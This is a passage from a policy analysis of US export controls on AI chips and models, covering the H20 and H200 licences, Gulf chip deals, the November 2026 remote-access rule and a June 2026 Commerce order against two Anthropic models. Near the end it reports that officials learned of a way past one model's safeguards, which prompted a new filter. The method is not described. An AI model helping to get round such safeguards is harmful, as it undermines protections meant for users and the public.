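Besides the thresholds, which apply to a product whoever buys it, the US government keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and people that it believes act against American security or foreign policy. Exporters usually need a licence to supply them with anything subject to US export rules, including ordinary goods, and BIS normally refuses. A committee drawn from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

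Huawei has been on the US Entity List since May 2019. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology or tools, which stopped the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying Huawei. The chip designers Biren and Moore Threads were added to the list in October 2023, and the AI lab Zhipu in January 2025. A listing cuts a company off from American suppliers, but the company can still operate. Zhipu has since released new models and sold shares to the public.

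A listed company can also try to buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later it suspended that rule for a year as part of the trade truce Trump and Xi had reached in Busan.

### From the H20 ban to the H200 licence

On 9 April 2025 BIS sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a stated transaction. The letter covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory speed or interconnect. BIS cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It had used the same kind of letter to stop sales of the A100 and H100 in August 2022, weeks before it published the first thresholds. Because these letters take effect at once and need no public consultation, Nvidia was left with a large stock of chips made for customers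 it could no longer supply.

The ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay Washington 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chips. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. Nvidia hoped for as much as $5 billion in H20 sales in one quarter but left them out of its forecast because of "geopolitical issues", according to Fortune (2025). According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, H20 sales in the quarter to October came to about $50 million, which would make Washington's share about $7.5 million. Sales were low because Beijing had discouraged purchases and large orders never arrived.

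On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, but faster memory. Washington was now willing to license a chip with more than six times the processing performance of the one it had blocked in April. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, on these terms:

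- *Performance.* The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory that delivers less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, only just qualifies, so BIS probably drew the limits around it.
- *Age.* The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Nvidia therefore cannot design a new chip to fit just under these limits, as it did with the earlier ones.
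- *Volume.* Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use at home, measured in total processing performance.
- *Priority.* Exports may not delay any American order or take factory capacity needed for American buyers.
- *Use.* The buyer may not be military, must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and must describe its security. The seller must list the remote users in China and seven other places.
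- *Testing.* An independent American laboratory must check samples from every shipment in the United States before it leaves.

BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, with each form taking roughly half an hour to fill in. The certifications take more work, and several depend on what a Chinese customer says about its own users. The easier review covers only exports from the United States, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Chips sent from anywhere else still face a presumption of refusal, even though TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan.

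Washington approved chip sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the shipments had stopped. She did not say why or whether they would resume.

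Beijing's import restrictions are the most likely cause. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) had reported earlier in the month that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. With so many chips already waiting, Nvidia had little reason to send more. The $2.4 billion would come to $4,000 a chip if it covered all 600,000, so most of them must have come from other sales, unless the 600,000 estimate is too high.

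Politics in Washington may also have influenced Nvidia's decision. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* links the affair to closer scrutiny of the company's Chinese sales. In Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, mentioned only "national security dynamics" that were changing its market. Whatever the reason, an American licence was no longer enough for Nvidia to serve these customers.

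### Who lobbied for what

Huang did the most to win both relaxations. He argued to Trump that America gains if China depends on American chips, and he lobbied for months before the H200 decision. His position went against the consensus. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that when the White House asked for comments on AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to propose giving China leading American hardware.

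Some officials adopted Huang's argument. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough that its developers would get "addicted" to American technology, a remark that angered Chinese officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave a milder reason for the H200 decision, saying that controlled sales would strengthen American technology (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). The change also followed trade talks with Beijing, so allowing the sales may have been partly a concession.

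Opponents included security experts and former officials of the first Trump administration, who wrote to Lutnick that selling the H20 endangered the American lead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would benefit if they were short of chips. Microsoft and Amazon, both large buyers of Nvidia's chips, supported a 2025 bill that would have given American customers priority in buying them. Nvidia fought the bill, and Congress left it out of that year's defence act, but the priority condition in the January rule has much the same effect for the H200. Tang reports that senators have since proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips.

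Each company's view of national security has thus matched its market position. Any of them could still be right, but this pattern is a reason to judge the controls by their results.

### Whether Washington may take a share

The 15 per cent arrangement was probably unlawful. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the services the exporter used. A share of revenue also depends on the value of the goods, and a licence costs BIS no more to process when the chips are expensive. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids BIS from charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

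The government's best defence is that the companies agreed to pay, and that the payment depended on sales rather than on the licence application. But a company that cannot sell without a licence can hardly refuse. No court has settled the question. Nvidia had the clearest grounds to sue but did not want to, because a lawsuit would have put the licences at risk.

Unlike the revenue share, the H200 charge is a 25 per cent import tariff, which the administration can collect when the chips arrive from Taiwan because they must pass through the United States for testing. The Constitution allows import duties, and a statute lets the president impose them for national security. A challenger could still argue that the tariff is in effect an export tax, since it exempts chips meant for American data centres and applies to chips brought in only for re-export. That case would be harder to win than one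 against the revenue share. If the tariff applied to the full value of the $2.4 billion in sales, it raised about $600 million in a quarter.

The charge does nothing for security, because the chips are just as useful to the Chinese army whether or not Nvidia pays. Washington's bargaining power comes from the licence requirement, which the rivalry created, but raising money is an ordinary fiscal aim.

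### What the controls cost companies

Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion after the April 2025 letter, mostly for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. It also could not ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. AMD took a charge of about $800 million over its own chip for China.

Demand elsewhere has more than covered these large sums. In 2023, China and the other places affected by the controls brought in 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and the company predicted that growth in other regions would more than make up for the loss. In the quarter with only $50 million of H20 sales, total revenue rose 62 per cent on the year before to $57 billion, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B amid AI spending*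 reports that data-centre revenue alone had reached $89 billion a quarter by August 2026. The H200 sales that ended in November were worth less than 3 per cent of that.

Huang measured the loss by the Chinese market Nvidia could have had, which he put at about $50 billion a year. He had a reason to estimate high, and the figure holds only if Beijing would let Chinese companies buy freely. Nvidia also still has business in China that doesn't depend on H200 licences. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

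Other suppliers have had no such boom to offset the effects of the controls. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used records of who supplied whom to compare American suppliers that had a Chinese customer newly restricted by BIS with suppliers that did not. In the weeks after the announcement, the affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to what the market's movements would predict. They lost an average of $857 million in market value each and $130 billion altogether, which implies about 150 suppliers. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

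The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted, and the study found no sign that they gained replacements at home or in friendly countries. A rule aimed at one buyer can therefore lead a company to lose many others. The study covers many industries and mostly concerns restrictions on named buyers, so it applies better to makers of components or factory tools than to Nvidia. Before BIS suspended the 2025 rule on subsidiaries, Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, expected the rule to cost it $600 million in the following financial year.

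### Whether the controls slow China

Chinese developers say they are short of compute. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to the smaller amount of compute used to train it. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, told a conference in Beijing that American labs had perhaps ten to a hundred times as much compute. He said that serving customers took up most of his team's supply, while the Americans could spend theirs on research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Part of the compute gap exists because American companies spend far more money.

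The shortage has also raised prices. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US does not license for sale to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. The Blackwell price is better evidence of the effect of American controls, since H200s have been scarce partly because China was holding them up at the border while the US allowed their sale.

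Huawei cannot yet fill the gap. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C processors in 2026. About as many Nvidia H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and each has roughly a quarter more processing performance than a 910C, so the held-up chips had more total processing performance than a year's planned output of 910Cs. Huawei's next design, the Ascend 950, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000 by the company's own figures, half that of the H200. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimated that all of Huawei's AI chips would provide about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, down from 5 per cent in 2025. McGuire favours strict controls, but he used generous assumptions about Huawei's production.

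DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule and could lawfully sell until October 2023. R1, released in January 2025, is therefore good evidence that the first threshold was badly drawn. It is much weaker evidence about the later thresholds, which had been in force for little more than a year. Phenomenal World argues that R1 shows the controls have failed, because either the ban worked and DeepSeek showed that good models do not need American chips, or DeepSeek got the chips illegally and the ban did not work. This leaves out the possibility that DeepSeek used American chips that were sold legally. Smuggling and renting computers abroad also weaken the controls, but they add expense and delay for buyers.

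The more serious objection is that the controls speed up China's self-reliance. Responding to the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's similar warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the excluded American ones. Chinese designs have won much of their home market, but market share exaggerates the change. Suppose Chinese companies sell 40 chips and Nvidia sells 360. If a ban cuts Nvidia's sales to 60, the Chinese share rises from 10 to 40 per cent even though Chinese factories make no more chips than before. Output is the better measure, and by that measure Huawei is still far behind.

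Beijing was also paying to build a chip industry before 2022, and its main national chip fund dates from 2014. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and brought it more customers, since Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia had to help Huawei improve its products. Lifting the controls does not seem to reverse this. When Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, Beijing restricted imports of both, so there is little evidence that Lutnick's plan to keep China dependent would work.

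The evidence up to December 2026 therefore supports the claim that the controls have slowed Chinese labs, though nobody has measured well by how much. The controls have probably also strengthened Chinese companies such as Huawei, whose chips may one day make the controls useless. If Aschenbrenner is right about the value of a short lead, a delay now is worth a stronger Huawei later. But the United States may be giving up a large market and helping to create a rival for little benefit if Ding is right.

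## Chips and data centres in third countries

The US–China rivalry limits companies that are neither American nor Chinese, because American export rules cover many chips that never enter the United States. A Malaysian company may need the US government's permission to buy a chip from a factory in Taiwan. Since November 2026 it may also need permission to let a large Chinese customer use its chips over the internet.

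### How US law follows a chip abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists the goods that American export rules cover. Suppose Nvidia designs an H200 in California, TSMC makes it in Taiwan and a Malaysian company wants to install it in Johor. The seller has to work through five questions:

1. *Did someone make the chip in the United States?* The rules cover American-made goods wherever they are. TSMC made this one in Taiwan, so they must apply on some other ground.
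2. *Does it contain American parts?* The rules normally cover a foreign product if controlled American parts and software make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent if it is going to a few heavily sanctioned countries. Nvidia's design does not count towards this share, because it is neither a part nor bundled software.
3. *Did American technology produce it?* The foreign direct product rule covers goods that a foreign factory makes directly from certain American technology or software. It also covers goods from a factory whose essential equipment comes from such technology. The H200 qualifies because of Nvidia's design, and TSMC's American tools would probably be enough without it.
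4. *Is it a controlled type?* The version of the rule for AI chips applies to those above the performance thresholds, which the H200 exceeds.
5. *Where is it going, and to whom?* In late 2024 this version covered chips bound for certain countries, including China, and chips for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) shows. It has since become worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

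The H200 in Johor is therefore under American jurisdiction, but whether the Malaysian company needs a licence depends on the country, the buyer and the use. Shipping the chip from Taiwan to Malaysia counts as a re-export, handing it to another Malaysian company is an in-country transfer, and sending it on to Shenzhen is another re-export. Each step can require its own licence. The US government cannot send inspectors into Malaysia without local consent, but it can cut a company off from future chips, and a data-centre operator can hardly stay in business without them.

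### Buying, diverting and renting

A Chinese company can get computing power outside China by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary, obtaining chips that someone has diverted after a lawful sale, or renting time on chips that another company owns.

| Route | Before 17 November 2023 | From 17 November 2023 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's subsidiary buys controlled chips abroad | Lawful in many countries | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
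| A middleman sends controlled chips to China without a licence | Unlawful from 2022 | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| A Chinese company rents chips abroad | Generally lawful | Generally lawful | The data centre needs a licence above a set volume |

The 2023 change tied the licence requirement to the location of the buyer's headquarters. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from setting up servers abroad to train their models, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). In 2025 some companies began to doubt that the requirement still applied, because BIS had moved part of it into a new rule and then said it would not enforce that rule.

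On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the licence requirement had applied all along. But it let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they already had. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS had not defined the term.

Chinese customers could still rent computing power abroad because BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying it over a network was not an export. Wiley's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that US export controls did not bar data centres abroad from serving Chinese customers before November 2026. The exceptions were suppliers who knew that the work would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS has now made claims about the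 legal status of earlier projects with Chinese remote users, which Morrison Foerster call contestable. Some operators may therefore have to defend contracts they thought were lawful.

### How many chips smugglers move

Smugglers brought an estimated 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security. The report's middle estimate was 140,000. The range is so wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Grunewald and Fist relied on press reports about smuggling networks and other public evidence. If all 140,000 were as fast as an H100, they would match about 175,000 of Huawei's 910C processors, or more than a quarter of the number Huawei planned to make in 2026.

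The Financial Times reported in July 2025, based on contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade, that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At roughly half a million dollars for an eight-chip server, that would be about 16,000 chips, or 64,000 a year at the same pace. Criminal cases provide better evidence but a lower figure. In December 2025, American prosecutors said a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

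Sales statistics are a poor guide to where chips go. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2 per cent. Many multinational companies pay for their chips in Singapore, so the high figure is less suspicious than it looks for so small a country.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control the whole chain with one rule. It required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains, and also controlled the weights of some closed models. The rule divided the world into three tiers:

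- *Close partners.* The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, had almost unrestricted access.
- *Most other countries.* About 120 countries, including Malaysia, India, Poland and the Gulf states, had caps. The basic allowance for each was about 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
- *Arms-embargoed countries.* China, Russia and about 20 others remained largely shut out.

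A buyer in the middle tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without using any of its country's allowance. Large cloud companies from the top tier could apply for a general authorisation to build abroad. Companies that received one had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

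The caps made diversion less attractive, because a country that let chips leak to China would use up its own allowance. They also kept most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and among its closest allies. But they restricted many buyers with no link to China. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, and the European Commission objected to the division. Oracle and Microsoft both stood to lose sales. Oracle called the rule one of the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry, and Microsoft warned that it would push countries towards Chinese suppliers.

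On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The promised replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could import H200s, or the more powerful Blackwell chips, without a licence.

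### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had less freedom. The US government had required licences for advanced chips going to both countries since 2023 and used them to bargain over conditions.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies. Its chief executive said in late 2023 that it could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. G42 sold its Chinese investments in early 2024. That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. No American law forbade an Emirati company from buying from Huawei, but G42 needed Nvidia's chips more than it needed Huawei's equipment.

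The Trump administration continued this approach on a much larger scale. In May 2025, two days after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, Trump announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that was planned to draw five gigawatts of power. American companies would run the data centres, and the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States that were at least as large and powerful. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting rules. A GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so each approval exceeded the Diffusion Rule's basic allowance for a whole country.

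The demand that G42 drop its Chinese suppliers clearly came from the rivalry. The promise to invest in American data centres did not reduce the risk that chips would reach China and looks more like ordinary economic bargaining.

### Megaspeed and the split in Washington

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Washington suspects of diverting Nvidia chips, used billions of dollars' worth of them to build data centres across South-East Asia. It rented their capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*. Renting out the capacity was generally lawful, but sending the chips to China was not. From November 2023, Megaspeed would have needed a licence just to buy the chips if it had a Chinese parent.

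The Commerce Department began investigating possible diversion in 2024. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. That month, BIS agents and local police inspected a site in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) attributes this timeline to the two departments. The Justice Department did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the Commerce inquiry.

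The case also exposed a dispute over how fast to act. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that his department and others had pressed for months for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, and that Commerce had obstructed it. When the new rule came out in November 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts such rules itself. Chris McGuire, who had estimated Huawei's output and favours strict controls, took the statement as proof that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". That is an inference, but it fits Bessent's account. Companies will still apply to BIS for licences, so the agency that reportedly resisted the rule will have a large influence on how strictly it is applied.

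### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It adds two licence requirements, and a company can be subject to either or both.

Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports must be filed monthly.

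The other rule depends on the data centre's customers and applies to exports to any country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant volumes" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The limit is 12 million TPP, whether in a single data centre or across several that are networked to work as one. BIS will decide applications case by case.

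The limit of 12 million TPP (total processing performance) allows a data centre to provide up to 757 of Nvidia's H200s, at 15,832 TPP each, or about 333 of its newer B200s, at about 36,000 each. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of H800s with a total of about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the limit. Data centres can therefore still serve small and medium-sized customers under the rule, but a training run like DeepSeek's would exceed the limit.

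### The same site under two owners

A hypothetical site in Johor orders 2,000 H200s. Its operator could be a Malaysian company or the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company. Renting 500 of the chips to Chinese companies would provide 7.9 million TPP, below the limit, while renting 1,000 to them would provide 15.8 million, above it.

| Chips rented to Chinese companies | Malaysian operator | American operator |
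|---|---|---|
| None | Licence, because of the country | No licence, but reports |
| 500 | Licence, because of the country | No licence, but reports |
| 1,000 | Licence on both grounds | Licence, because of the customers |

The American company's exemption covers only the country requirement, so the company doesn't have to apply for a licence for each shipment but must still comply with the limit on Chinese customers. The Malaysian company needs a licence even if all its customers are Malaysian hospitals. Without one, it could still own the building and let an American company install and own the chips, but it would then be a landlord rather than a cloud provider.

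The limit also applies after chips have arrived. If either operator starts with no Chinese customers and later rents 1,000 chips to one, it needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule appeared must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies.

The rule still has some gaps. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s at each of several unconnected sites without any site passing the limit. These chips would work well for answering users' questions, but would not help much with training one large model, because that requires the chips to exchange data constantly. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, which choose the videos or products that users see. The same chips can train a language model, so the exemption relies on operators checking what their customers do. The rule also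 seems not to cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported.

### Host countries and cloud companies

Malaysia has the most to lose among the five countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts expect closer scrutiny of chips to slow growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government has chosen to cooperate. It began requiring permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips in July 2025, and it has told data centres to comply with the new rule. On 17 November, shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the data-centre business, fell by as much as 19 per cent during the day, as EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reported. The fall reflects investors' fears, but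 the rule may do less damage than they feared because BIS may approve many licences.

*US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) predicted in August that the burden of compliance would fall on South-East Asian cloud companies and data-centre operators. They must now find out who ultimately owns their customers. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest. American cloud companies do better under this rule than they would have under the Diffusion Rule, because they can build as much as they like in Malaysia while local competitors wait for licences. The security argument for exempting American companies is that Washington can inspect and punish them more easily. But the exemption also wins them business, whether or not it keeps chips from China.

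The US government has not decided how much it wants American companies to build abroad. When it announced the rule, it promised to promote American technology around the world. But on 20 November Trump said that the United States would not allow data centres to go to other countries because "China will take all of them", and threatened "tremendous penalties". He gave no details and said he had not yet briefed his officials.

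Host countries that find the terms too strict have few alternatives for now. In May 2025, on the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules. Huawei also has few chips to spare for Malaysia.

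## Controls on models and on who may use them

Foreigners who cannot buy or rent advanced chips can still use American AI models over the internet. The models run on servers under American control, and only questions and answers cross the border. The Commerce Department can use export law to stop this only if giving access to a model counts as an export, and American companies had long relied on official advice that it does not. In June 2026 the department took the opposite view in a private letter to Anthropic, which then switched off its two newest models for every customer, including Americans.

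### What counts as a release

Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. That country is where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so an engineer who was born in China and is now a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule does not apply to American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they were born.

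"Technology" here means information needed to develop, make or use a product. Something counts as a release only if it reveals that technology, or a program's source code, to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a brief look at an item may reveal nothing, and that the mere possibility of access is not a release. Labs can share a model with foreigners in several ways, which the law treats differently.

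*Giving the weights to a foreign engineer* is very probably a release, because anyone with the weights and the architecture has the whole working model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls the weights the cleanest fit for export law. But many exports need no licence, and the lab would need one only if BIS had put the weights on its control list or had sent the lab an "is informed" letter about them.

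Answering a foreign user's prompt is probably not a release of the model, because the user receives text and never sees the weights, architecture or source code. In its long-standing opinions on cloud computing, BIS has held that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A particular answer could still be a release if it gave someone the information needed to build controlled hacking software, since that answer might itself be controlled technology. This argument better supports controlling dangerous answers than controlling all use of the model.

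*Distillation* gives a foreign lab some of a model's abilities without its weights. The Commerce Department could argue that access which allows such copying amounts to a release, but its treatment of object code, the nearest comparison in its own rules, suggests otherwise. Object code is the version of a program that computers run, translated from the source code that programmers write. People can hardly read it, but engineers can work back from it, slowly and imperfectly, to something like the source. Even so, the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. According to the Harvard Law Review, there is no reason to treat distillation more strictly. The department's best answer is that distillation now happens on an industrial scale, while working back from object code remains laborious.

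Publishing a model's weights gives foreigners the model itself, but export rules do not cover technology or software that is freely available to the public. A lab that lets anyone download its model therefore needs no export licence.

### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put model weights on the control list for the first time, under entry 4E091. The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 30 times the estimated total for DeepSeek's V3. A common estimate of training compute is six calculations per active weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. V3 has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

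The rule did not cover published weights. It also did not cover closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could download something as good. Each advance in open-weight models, including Chinese ones, would therefore have exempted more American closed models.

BIS never enforced the control-list entry and formally deleted it in a November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster. In June 2026, officials wanted to stop foreigners from using an Anthropic model but had no working entry to rely on, so they sent a letter.

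### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

On Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before it could give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood that officials had learned of a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The company considered the problem minor. David Sacks, by then a former White House official, called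 it grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

The order did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans, but Anthropic had no quick, reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that day and left its older models running. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access while it was evaluating them, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported.

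BIS had already used "is informed" letters to stop Nvidia's chip sales to China, and such letters often come before a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found that the method was not new but called the breadth of this order unprecedented. Earlier letters typically concerned sales to particular buyers or countries.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

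On 26 June Lutnick eased the order, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 but limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request.

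The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported method but also stops harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and compute for testing them. Although it no longer needed a licence, it was still coordinating with officials on which additional American and foreign partners could use Mythos 5.

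Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the order. He said that "is informed" letters do not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments do review licence applications. BIS can therefore involve fewer officials when it imposes a licence requirement than when it grants a licence.

### Whether the order was lawful

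Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also relied on a section of the export regulations that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The government had a serious argument. A model that finds security holes could help a hostile intelligence service, and some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence. The Commerce Department could also point to the Treasury's sanctions on Russia, which already cover some cloud services. Hoefer's *Did the US Government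 Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) adds a practical reason for acting early: nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.

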